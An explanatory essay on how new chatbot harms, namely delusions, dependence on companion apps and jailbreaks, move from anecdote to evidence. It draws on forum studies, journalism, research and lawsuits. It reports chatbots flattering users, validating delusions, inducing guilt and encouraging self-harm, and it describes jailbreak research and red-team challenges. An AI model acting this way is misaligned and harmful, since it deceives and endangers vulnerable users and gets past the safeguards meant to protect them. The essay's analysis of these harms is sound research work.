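# How new kinds of AI harm go from anecdote to accepted evidence

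## What it takes for a reported harm to be accepted

Some users of AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, along with relatives and doctors, have reported harms that had no established name: delusions that grew during long conversations, dependence on a chatbot as a friend or partner, and safeguards that failed when someone worded a request a certain way. Such reports mostly start as one person's story. Turning a story into evidence that doctors, companies or regulators will accept takes a lot of work, and most of the methods for doing this come from medicine.

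*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California who was using ChatGPT to outline scripts when, by her account, messages about her past lives began to appear. Under the name Solara, the chatbot generated an elaborate history in which she was 42,000 years old, and then a time and a beach where she would meet a soulmate from 87 earlier lives. Small repeatedly asked whether any of this was real, and she says the chatbot never retracted it. She was soon using it for more than ten hours a day. She went to the beach dressed for a date, but nobody came. ChatGPT generated an apology, then more promises, and a few weeks later she waited at a Los Angeles bookstore for a second meeting. When that didn't happen either, she stopped believing the chatbot.

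Bond had transcripts, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT generated the promise of a meeting on the beach. But we have only Small's word that she never prompted the talk of past lives. She already believed in past lives, and there is no way to check what she would have come to believe without the chatbot. Her story also can't show how many other people have had similar experiences. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* retold it and added similar accounts from members of one support group. Retelling Small's story doesn't add another case, and the group's members found each other because they had the same experience, so their accounts can't show how common it is.

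Small's story is an anecdote, meaning a single account of a harm that nobody collected by a set procedure. But it is detailed and partly documented, and it gives an investigator somewhere to start.

### Why a chatbot agrees with its user

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers set those values by having the program repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The program learns to continue almost any text plausibly, but what it writes may be false. Further training turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write new responses, rates them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings can reflect,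 among other things, whether users like an answer.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. If a user says he has found a way to predict the stock market, a sycophantic chatbot calls the method groundbreaking.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes this worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training just described.) Take a question in which the user has signalled a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that agree with the user before this training, and let $\Delta$ be the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones. Under light training of strength $\beta$, the share of agreeing answers changes by roughly

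$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,\Delta .$$

So the direction depends only on the sign of $\Delta$. If raters even slightly prefer agreement to correction on that question, training pushes the model toward the user's mistake. With $p = 0.2$ and both $\beta$ and $\Delta$ at 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to about 24%. A model that almost never endorses the error before training changes little, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero.

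Shapira and colleagues had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions. $\Delta$ was positive on roughly 30–40% of the questions, meaning the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher, so training on approval doesn't push toward agreement everywhere. The experiment used questions with known answers and did not test whether raters reward agreement more or less when a user is talking about past lives.

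OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model Small was using, by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The update can't have started Small's strange conversations, which began weeks before it.

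Long use may matter more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interaction history from 38 users and found that models tended to agree more when they had that history. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, a 45% increase for one Google model. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Sycophancy persists in newer models. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) covers a study from UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly talk popular models out of established scientific facts.

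A companion app is a chatbot sold or used as a friend, partner or confidant. NPR's *I went on a date with my AI dream guy* (2025) describes one, Replika, in which the user picks the companion's name, face, personality and job title. Customers come to these apps for warmth, so it is hard to tell sycophancy from the product working as intended.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask for dangerous instructions as dialogue in a play. Jailbreaks are much easier to verify than delusions, because anyone who has the wording can try it on the same model twenty times and count how often it works, while nobody can repeat Small's experience.

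### From a story to something countable

Drug safety specialists call a suspicion worth investigating a signal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) looks for side effects in the World Health Organization's global database of reports on medicines. Its *What is a signal?* defines a signal as a hypothesis, typically resting on more than one report, that justifies further assessment but does not establish cause. For chatbots, a signal would be information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm. An example would be three hospitals, with no contact between them, each admitting a patient whom the same chatbot had encouraged in a secret mission. The number of reports needed is not fixed. According to UMC's *General information on signals in WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter*, it depends on how serious the event is and how good the information is.

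The next step is to count cases, which requires a case definition, a written rule for deciding whether a person counts as a case. For chatbots, it might require a fixed false belief that began or worsened during at least two weeks of daily use, with the chat log to confirm it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American diagnostic manual's description of delusions as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Small kept her belief when no one met her at the beach but gave it up when no one met her at the bookstore, so a strict definition would probably exclude her, while a loose one would include her.

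A case definition can reasonably be loose or strict, depending on its purpose. *Lesson 1*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives a very loose definition of a suspected case of rubella: any generalized rash that comes on suddenly. This catches nearly every true case, but also catches measles and drug allergies. Someone looking for the cause of an outbreak wants a strict definition, so that everyone counted as a case really has the disease. A definition also doesn't require a laboratory test. Doctors define Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness, by fever, at least four of five physical signs, and the absence of a more reasonable explanation.

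According to Au Yeung and colleagues, there is no agreed definition yet of AI-associated delusions, meaning false fixed beliefs that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The popular label "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, and they warn that people may already be stretching it to cover mania without psychosis and intense emotional dependence. Two counts of "AI psychosis" may therefore cover different conditions. A provisional definition would still help. Health officials published a first definition of SARS before anyone had established its cause, and revised it several times within months.

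Turning a count into a rate also requires a denominator, the number of people or conversations exposed. Fifty reported delusions would suggest a much higher rate among ten thousand chatbot users than among hundreds of millions. The CDC illustrates this with births. Pennsylvania had over twelve times as many as Delaware in one year, but Delaware had the higher birth rate. Counts of online posts also lack a denominator. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), which used 73 keywords to find users' posts about sycophancy, warns that its totals do not measure true prevalence.

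So many people use chatbots that coincidence alone will produce many apparent cases of harm. If, for illustration, 20 of every 100,000 people developed psychosis each year regardless of chatbot use, there would be 160,000 new cases a year among the 800 million weekly users OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT, even if the product caused none. All of those people would have recent chat logs, and some of the logs would be full of delusional material, because people write about what preoccupies them.

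The remaining problem is confounding, where a third factor could explain both the heavy chatbot use and the harm. For example, a woman in the first days of mania may stop sleeping and spend her nights talking to a chatbot, in which case the mania explains both the long conversations and the delusions. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026) describes a case from Denmark with several possible confounders. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, came to believe during weeks of intense ChatGPT use that he belonged to a secret movement protecting Europe from American tariffs. He was also finishing a master's thesis, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. Sleep loss seems a weaker explanation in his case, since his smartwatch generally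 showed about eight hours a night, although his family had noticed him sleeping less on a trip at the start.

In *Chatbots and delusions*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard lists sleep deprivation among the ways a chatbot might bring on mania. If the conversation keeps someone up, lost sleep is a step between the chatbot and the illness, so a study that adjusts for sleep will understate the chatbot's effect.

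### Four questions inside "is it real?"

People who argue over whether a chatbot harm is real are often arguing about different questions: whether it happens at all, whether the chatbot contributed, how often it happens, and who it happens to.

A single well-documented case can show that a chatbot sometimes validates a user's delusions. The Danish man's psychiatrist read the full log of his correspondence with ChatGPT and found that it had validated his delusions throughout, even while he was on the ward. It is much harder to establish whether the chatbot contributed to the illness, and judging cause in a single patient takes specialized skill. Au Yeung and colleagues raise the possibility that in some patients the chatbot supplies the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. The Danish patient is sure that his would never have developed without ChatGPT, and the psychiatrists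 agree with him but concede that they can't know.

Theory can lend a reported harm some support by showing that it is possible, but no model can establish whether it happened to a particular person. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, and shows that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead that user into confident false belief. In the model, the effect persists even if the chatbot is restricted to factual statements or the user is told about sycophancy. The harm therefore does not require a careless or irrational user.

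A harm can be accepted as real before anyone knows how often it occurs or who is most at risk. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a study at one large medical center where 61% of the cases involved patients in a first episode of psychosis. That figure is a share of cases, not a measure of risk. To tell whether first-episode patients are especially vulnerable, one would also need to know what share of all the center's psychosis patients were in a first episode, and whether clinicians asked all patients about chatbots equally often.

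The question of "in whom" also involves a dispute about whether the people affected were already ill. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) noted in *You're Not Crazy* that it was unclear to what extent the cases in the media were new psychosis or a worsening of existing illness. News stories often mention that a person had no earlier diagnosis, but clinicians who spoke to TIME cautioned that undetected risk factors may already have been present.

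### Who accepts, on what evidence

Different people accept a reported harm at different points, because they need different evidence. Small needed no study, because she had her own transcripts and news stories about other users had shown her she wasn't alone. Professional bodies ask for more. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that "we just don't have the empirical evidence", only many anecdotes. But the association was already convening an expert panel on chatbots in therapy, so a professional body can start work on a subject well before it accepts a causal claim.

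Companies can move fastest when the evidence is on their own servers. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update on a Friday, concluded from user feedback and internal signals by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. In those three days it accepted that the model's behaviour was faulty, a much weaker claim than that the model had made anyone ill.

A court, by contrast, decides one plaintiff's case. In *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*, Prada (2026) reports on a California man's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode before he attempted suicide. In American civil cases, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and a jury can decide that without knowing how common the harm is.

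Regulators may start with very little evidence. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. Au Yeung and colleagues think the underlying problem is that clinicians see patients but not the inside of the model, developers see conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have power but "no signal to act on". The claim about regulators seems overstated, since the same article cites a letter in which American state attorneys general pressed the leading AI companies over sycophantic and delusional output.

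All this makes detection lag, the time between the first occurrence of a harm and its recognition, a slippery quantity until one says whose recognition is meant. It is easier to handle as a chain of intervals between six events:

1. the first harm
2. the first public post about it
3. the first major news report
4. the first case report, a clinician's published account of one patient
5. the first systematic study
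6. the first official or company action

The total lag is the sum of the five intervals. The name of any shorter lag must include its end point, as in "lag to first case report". The events can occur in a different order. For example, a company may withdraw a model within days, before any clinician has published, which makes the interval between those two events negative.

The Danish patient's case shows how a reported harm can go unexamined until a newspaper gets involved. He mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department on the night he arrived, but nobody followed it up. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article on chatbot delusions and contacted the journalist. The article used American cases, and the journalist had looked for a Danish one without success. While the journalist was researching a second article, the patient's psychiatrist read the chat log, revised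 the diagnosis in light of it, and later wrote the case report.

The first harm is the hardest part of the chain to identify. The "first" is only the earliest that anyone has found, and earlier patients may have said much the same thing to a doctor who had no reason to write it down. Any lag measured from the earliest known case is therefore a minimum.

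## Forum posts: companion apps, delusions and jailbreaks

Many of the earliest known accounts of chatbot harm are posts on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. A post's strength as evidence depended heavily on whether it was about companion apps, delusions or jailbreaks.

### Replika's users

Users of the companion app Replika have had a subreddit, r/Replika, since about the time the app launched in 2017. Two academic studies with data from spring 2019 found mostly benefits from the app and no worrying harm to mental health. For *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues instead studied posts from the subreddit. In April 2021 they searched an archive of nearly everything ever posted on Reddit for r/Replika posts containing any of several dozen terms, such as "lonely", "therapist" and "panic attack". The search returned 742 posts, and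 removing duplicates, empty posts and 154 posts unrelated to mental health left 582 from 500 usernames.

The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the posts instead of starting with a hypothesis. Two of them labelled each incident in 90 posts and merged the labels into broader codes, which eventually numbered more than 70. One researcher then coded every post. Before each weekly meeting, two colleagues independently coded another 20, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached consensus. The paper gives no figure for how often the coders agreed before these discussions.

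The central finding was what Laestadius and colleagues call emotional dependence, an excessive attachment in which people keep using the app even though it distresses them. Heavy social media users do that too, but some Replika users also believed that the app needed *them*. Replika generated messages about being lonely and missing the user, and one person who feared becoming "addicted" imagined their Replika sitting by the phone, waiting. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika and couldn't bring themselves to delete it. Users also posted screenshots of much worse output, including a reply agreeing that it would be good if the user killed themselves.

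Negative experiences appeared in 218 of the posts and positive ones in 144. That ratio can't be generalised to all Replika users, because a search for words like "suicidal" will mostly find people in distress. The app had over 10 million users by 2022, so 500 usernames is about one user in 20,000. Each post described a user at one point in time, so nobody could follow a user from first download to dependence. Lonely users generally wrote that they had been lonely before they found Replika, and several who had been suicidal wrote that it had helped them, one calling it a "lifeline". The posts do establish that a recognisable form of dependence existed among some users by 2021, which the earlier studies had missed.

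The posts about software updates are better evidence of cause. Distraught posts on the subreddit increased whenever Luka, the company behind Replika, made a major change. A bereavement or a relapse could explain one user's distress, but it can't explain why many users got worse at the same time, just after an update. The biggest disruption in the study came in late 2020, when Luka moved free features into a paid subscription. People wrote that they had lost friends and partners and couldn't afford to pay to get them back, and some mentioned self-harm.

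A larger disruption followed in early February 2023, when Luka removed erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. Users wrote that their companions had turned cold overnight, and the subreddit's moderators posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before February. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, treated the removal as a natural experiment. They found that users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, and that those who felt this way tended to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one.

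The removal clearly upset people, and the posts show that a company can hurt attached users by changing a product. They don't show that having a Replika was harmful, because people can also be upset at losing something that was good for them. The claim they do support is narrower, but more awkward for Luka because it concerns the company's own decision.

### A thread about delusions

In spring 2025 someone started a thread on the ChatGPT subreddit titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". The poster's partner had come to believe that ChatGPT was giving him answers to the universe. According to Deccan Herald's summary of the post, the chatbot addressed him as a sort of messiah. Other users replied with accounts of their own relatives, and a Rolling Stone reporter followed up on some of these accounts.

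Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* relays several of the resulting stories. One person's partner talked about a war between light and darkness and said ChatGPT had given him blueprints for a teleporter. A man said his wife was remaking her life as a spiritual adviser, with readings "powered by ChatGPT Jesus". A 41-year-old woman's husband wept while reading messages to her in which ChatGPT called him a "spiral starchild". The reporter, Miles Klee, said more about that marriage in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. The husband had begun using a chatbot around 2023, at first to help write messages to his wife, and by her account she hardly recognised him within a few weeks. At their last meeting he made her turn off her phone because he thought someone was spying on him.

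If her dates are right, his trouble may have started well over a year before the thread. Until then, she presumably had nowhere to report it where it would have been connected with similar cases. The thread gave people a name for the problem and a place to compare experiences.

The similarity between the accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who replies under a title containing the word "psychosis" already knows what kind of story belongs there. Nearly all the replies were also second-hand. A wife can report that her husband has stopped making sense, and perhaps what he read aloud to her, but she usually hasn't seen how the conversation began or whether he or the chatbot first raised the idea of a mission. But one user with schizophrenia, stable on medication, objected that ChatGPT would keep affirming them if they were becoming psychotic. Other people could test that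 prediction about the chatbot's output.

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, had started collecting accounts before the thread appeared. A relative of his had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* says Brisson launched the Human Line Project at the end of March 2025, while the relative was still in hospital. Futurism dates the founding to the summer, probably because the support group took shape then. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, was one of the group's first members, and his own three-week delusion began only in May, after he asked ChatGPT about pi.

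Brisson searched Reddit for people describing similar experiences, messaged them, and asked them to fill in a Google form. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recalls messaging about 25 people in the first week and getting around ten responses, six of which involved a death or a hospitalization. In Dupré's *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"*, he remembers six out of eight. Neither figure shows how common these outcomes are, because Brisson was looking for people whose experience had been bad enough to post about, and those with the worst stories had the most reason to answer a stranger.

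The group grew quickly. When Dupré wrote about it, it had over two dozen active members and had collected more than 50 completed forms. By early 2026 it had around 200 members, according to NPR, and had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Researchers later analysed 185 reports gathered through the project. The group moved from a Reddit chat to Discord, a platform for group conversations, and its moderators put members in touch with journalists and scientists.

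Members also noticed that many of their episodes had begun or worsened in late April and early May 2025, and suspected that the cause was an update that let ChatGPT draw on a user's whole chat history. The suspicion is reasonable, but the timing is poor evidence for it. The Reddit thread and the first news stories came out in those same weeks, so people whose troubles began then were the most likely to find the group. At least one case also began earlier, since Brisson's relative was already in hospital in March.

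Their other observation seems stronger to me than the timing would be to anyone:

 the same odd words, among them "recursion", "glyph" and "spiral", kept turning up in the transcripts of people who had never met. A developer who had watched a friend's family fall apart searched the web for such words and found hundreds of pages and manifestos. The likeliest common source is the model itself. Still, a search for particular words finds only pages that contain them, and writing in that style doesn't prove that the writer is deluded.

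For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about what it had been like to go through such a spiral. The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60–90 minutes each. According to their poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, all nine came from an online community for people with this experience, and the number of participants had risen to fifteen by April 2026.

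Participants often began with practical uses such as productivity or writing, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on subjects like quantum physics and cryptography. Most had not been looking for anything mystical. The chatbot praised the work heavily, and some participants came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several came to believe it was conscious. Some acted on their beliefs by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents, and participants lost sleep, money and relationships. One later tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Another had no plans to give up chatbots, being "too productive with them".

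Interviews like these give the order of events, which forum posts rarely do. But the participants were recalling those events months later, after many conversations with fellow members about what had happened to them, and a shared account can shape memory. Chat logs offer a partial check. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of its participants also gave interviews for the companion project, and that the interviews matched the logs. This makes the accounts more believable, but adding the two studies' samples together would count some people twice.

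The same goes for press coverage. Brooks told his story to the New York Times, helped found the support group and is suing OpenAI. The anonymous Toronto man in Dupré's reporting, whose delusion also started with a question about pi, is almost certainly Brooks.

### Jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were sharing prompts that got past its refusals. Any reader could test a prompt within minutes, so it didn't matter whether the person who posted it was honest, mentally well or identifiable.

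OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, that jailbreaks still existed and could produce content that broke its rules. ChatGPT had been released less than four months earlier.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) then studied the sharing itself. For *"Do Anything Now"*, they collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks and grouped them by similar wording into 131 clusters of prompts, which the paper calls "communities". Twenty-eight accounts kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Over the year, sharing moved from forums toward the prompt-collecting websites.

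To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues wrote 30 questions in each of 13 areas that developers forbid, 390 in all. They combined each question with 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest clusters, and asked every combination five times, because a chatbot can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A full run took 107,250 attempts. Across six models, no developer's safeguards were effective in every area. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

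The quick proof that jailbreaks worked gave companies something to measure, though it did not lead to a quick fix. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, from December 2024, reports results on several sets of jailbreaks, including ones the company had found in real ChatGPT traffic and a benchmark built by academics. By 2025 companies routinely included such results in the documents published with major releases. Companies also invited attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of its Claude model with new safeguards to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through every level of the challenge, one of them with a single approach that worked on all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But its experts needed about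 ten minutes to do so for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later.

All of this concerns text that a model produces. A successful jailbreak shows that a safeguard fails, which is the claim companies accepted quickly. Nobody can tell from a jailbreak post whether anyone used the answer to hurt someone, and Shen and colleagues didn't try to find out. If the question had been how many injuries jailbreaks had caused, the evidence would have come in as slowly as it did for delusions.

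Strangers can check what a model wrote, but not how it affected someone's life. Most harms involve both. When a Replika user posts a screenshot of a cruel reply, other users can put the same question to the app, but they can't observe what the reply did to the person who received it. Reports of delusions can also be partly checked. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users who reported harm, fed them to other models, and scored the replies. Every model showed at least some of the behaviours linked to delusions.

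GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. When the researchers ran it again on the same conversations, it scored 50.3% for delusion-related behaviour, against 86.2% in the originals. They had expected a gap because they had deliberately picked harmful passages. Users who post screenshots also pick the worst passages, so a stranger who tries to reproduce one will often get something milder, even if the screenshot is real.

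Delusions are also harder in practice to document in a forum post than jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually fits into a single post, but the logs from just 19 people in the same group's earlier study ran to 391,562 messages and contained many things people wouldn't want strangers to read. Until a user shares such a log, outsiders can't check even the part of a delusion that it records.

### Who doesn't post

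People in the middle of a delusion don't report harm because they don't recognise it. James, a member of the support group from upstate New York, spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and kept it secret so that the company couldn't stop him. He told NPR that he still believed in the mission when he came across the newspaper article about Brooks and recognised himself. If someone had surveyed him a week earlier, he would presumably have described a breakthrough. Relatives can report some of the harm that the person doesn't see. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), first-hand and second-hand accounts differed by 37.9 percentage points in how often they reported loss of insight, meaning the person's failure to recognise that something was wrong.

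People who lack insight into their delusions do post, but they write about their discoveries. In May 2025, moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit for enthusiasts of AI progress, announced that they had been quietly banning such users. They had banned "over 100" so far, and the number had risen that month. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes a moderator as saying that there were far more of these people than anyone realised. Moderators aren't clinicians, and some of the banned users may only have been eccentric, but this was one of the first counts of any kind. The moderators banned these users because they found their posts a nuisance, and in doing so they removed evidence.

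Others recover and keep quiet. Brooks and the developer in the support group both met people who insisted that the user must have been ill or stupid. Posts from people who are visibly unwell can also go viral, and Klee thinks part of the appeal for viewers is feeling superior. People who have seen this happen have a good reason not to post.

Language also limits which cases researchers see. All the posts in the Replika study were in English, and Moore, Anthis and colleagues excluded eight logs because they were not. A user harmed by conversations in Portuguese or Hindi could be missing from the forums, the support group and the research that recruits through both.

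The largest group missing from forum posts is users who weren't harmed, because they have little reason to write about it. Collecting more posts doesn't fix this, since the results depend on which forums researchers choose. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, two communities that exist to discuss harm and distress. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) drew on a subreddit for people in relationships with chatbots, and its review of earlier research found evidence of both relief from loneliness and growing dependence. Someone who read only the first two forums would think much worse of chatbots than someone who read only the third, and neither could work out how many users are harmed.

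## Journalism, lawsuits and official letters

Readers of the Reddit thread "Chatgpt induced psychosis" could not tell whether the woman who posted it had a real partner with a real delusion. Klee (2025) interviewed her, a 27-year-old teacher, for *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, which Rolling Stone published on 4 May 2025. The magazine withheld her name at her request, but a reporter had now spoken to her and could ask follow-up questions. She had also read her partner's chat logs, so she knew first-hand what ChatGPT had written to him.

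Reporters have several other ways to check a story. A full transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and in what order. Relatives can often say when the person began to change. Hospital and court records can confirm an admission or an arrest, though they are unlikely to include chatbot use unless somebody asked about it.

Reporters also ask companies for comment, and the answers are sometimes informative. In a New York Times story that August, Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory (Longreads, 2025). Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI, so her comment suggests that the problem isn't limited to ChatGPT.

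### The stories of 2025

Futurism soon repeated the Rolling Stone story. Tangermann opened by suggesting that ChatGPT may be driving "countless" users into psychosis, when the evidence was still one thread and some interviews. Futurism later did its own reporting, including the story on Brisson's support group.

The New York Times covered the subject on 13 June. One case from that period involved a 42-year-old accountant in New York who had become convinced, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he was living in a simulation. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, he asked ChatGPT whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, and it assured him that he would not fall. His delusion ended after he asked further questions.

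The Times story of 8 August, about Allan Brooks, is much better documented. Hill and Freedman (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, worked from the transcript of his conversations, which ran to more than a million words. They could verify that ChatGPT kept reassuring Brooks when he asked whether his mathematical theory was real, and could see who had introduced each idea. The theory could also be checked by testing whether its formula broke encryption.

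Other parts of the story depend on what people told the reporters. According to the reprint in DT Next, Brooks had no history of mental illness, which a chat log can't confirm. The delusion ended when he took the theory to Google's Gemini, which dismissed it. That doesn't show Gemini is the safer product, because it was given the theory without 300 hours of enthusiastic conversation beforehand.

Transcripts can also mislead, because a sycophantic chatbot tends to agree when the user accuses it of doing harm. In July the Wall Street Journal ran a story under the headline "He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse." Such an admission is more of the same sycophancy, and the useful evidence is in the earlier messages.

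### What a lawsuit adds

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit of its kind in the United States against an AI company.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them.

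After a death, families can often get the chat log from the person's phone or account, and their lawyers quote it in the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reprints one message from the Zane Shamblin case, a warm farewell that ChatGPT sent after Shamblin indicated he was about to end his life.

However, a complaint contains only allegations. The lawyers choose which lines to quote, and usually nobody swears to the contents. OpenAI's formal answer to the Raines, filed in November 2025, described the same conversations but denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it.

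Sworn evidence comes later, in written declarations and in depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath. Each side must also hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery, which can produce material that users and reporters cannot get, such as a company's internal tests and staff messages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raines' claim that OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. Lawyers would need OpenAI's records or testimony from its staff to find out whether somebody made that choice, because a chat log can show only that ChatGPT continued such a conversation.

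The Raines also argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. Under strict product liability, they would have to prove that the defect contributed to their son's death, but not that OpenAI was careless. Psychiatrists find the same causal question hard to answer for a single patient.

Neither case has produced a verdict. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's suit proceed, and a paper from George Mason University (2026) highlights the point that Character.AI may count as a product under liability law. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will test those facts. *AI Companies Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms.

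Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. In a sworn declaration, the chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs and investors' worries about litigation. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026).

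The bankruptcy also puts evidence at risk. The app has about 12 million monthly users, and the company argues that its privacy policy lets it transfer their chats to a buyer. Thirty-nine states and the federal official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Users have good reason to want their chats kept private, but they are the best record of what the app's chatbots wrote to people who later came to harm. A sale or a shutdown could put the chats out of investigators' reach.

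The Raine case is still pending. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, including Brooks's. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. The order also barred new discovery motions until a judge took charge of the whole group. By August 2026 that judge had approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more suits followed in October, and the organisation behind them expects these suits to join the group.

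### News stories as research data

In mid-2025, psychiatrists who wanted to study chatbot delusions had almost no published cases from their own profession. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and a colleague had noticed chatbots validating patients' delusional beliefs. Morrin then turned to the press for more cases, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. In their preprint, *Delusions by design?*, Morrin and colleagues argued that psychiatry had concentrated on purpose-built therapy tools, while people with mental illness would increasingly use general chatbots in daily life.

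The team's review had 17 cases when Scientific American covered it in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. The version published in The Lancet Psychiatry in March 2026 drew on about 20 media reports, so journalists had made the first selection of cases. The review couldn't include anyone who had kept quiet or whose story an editor had turned down.

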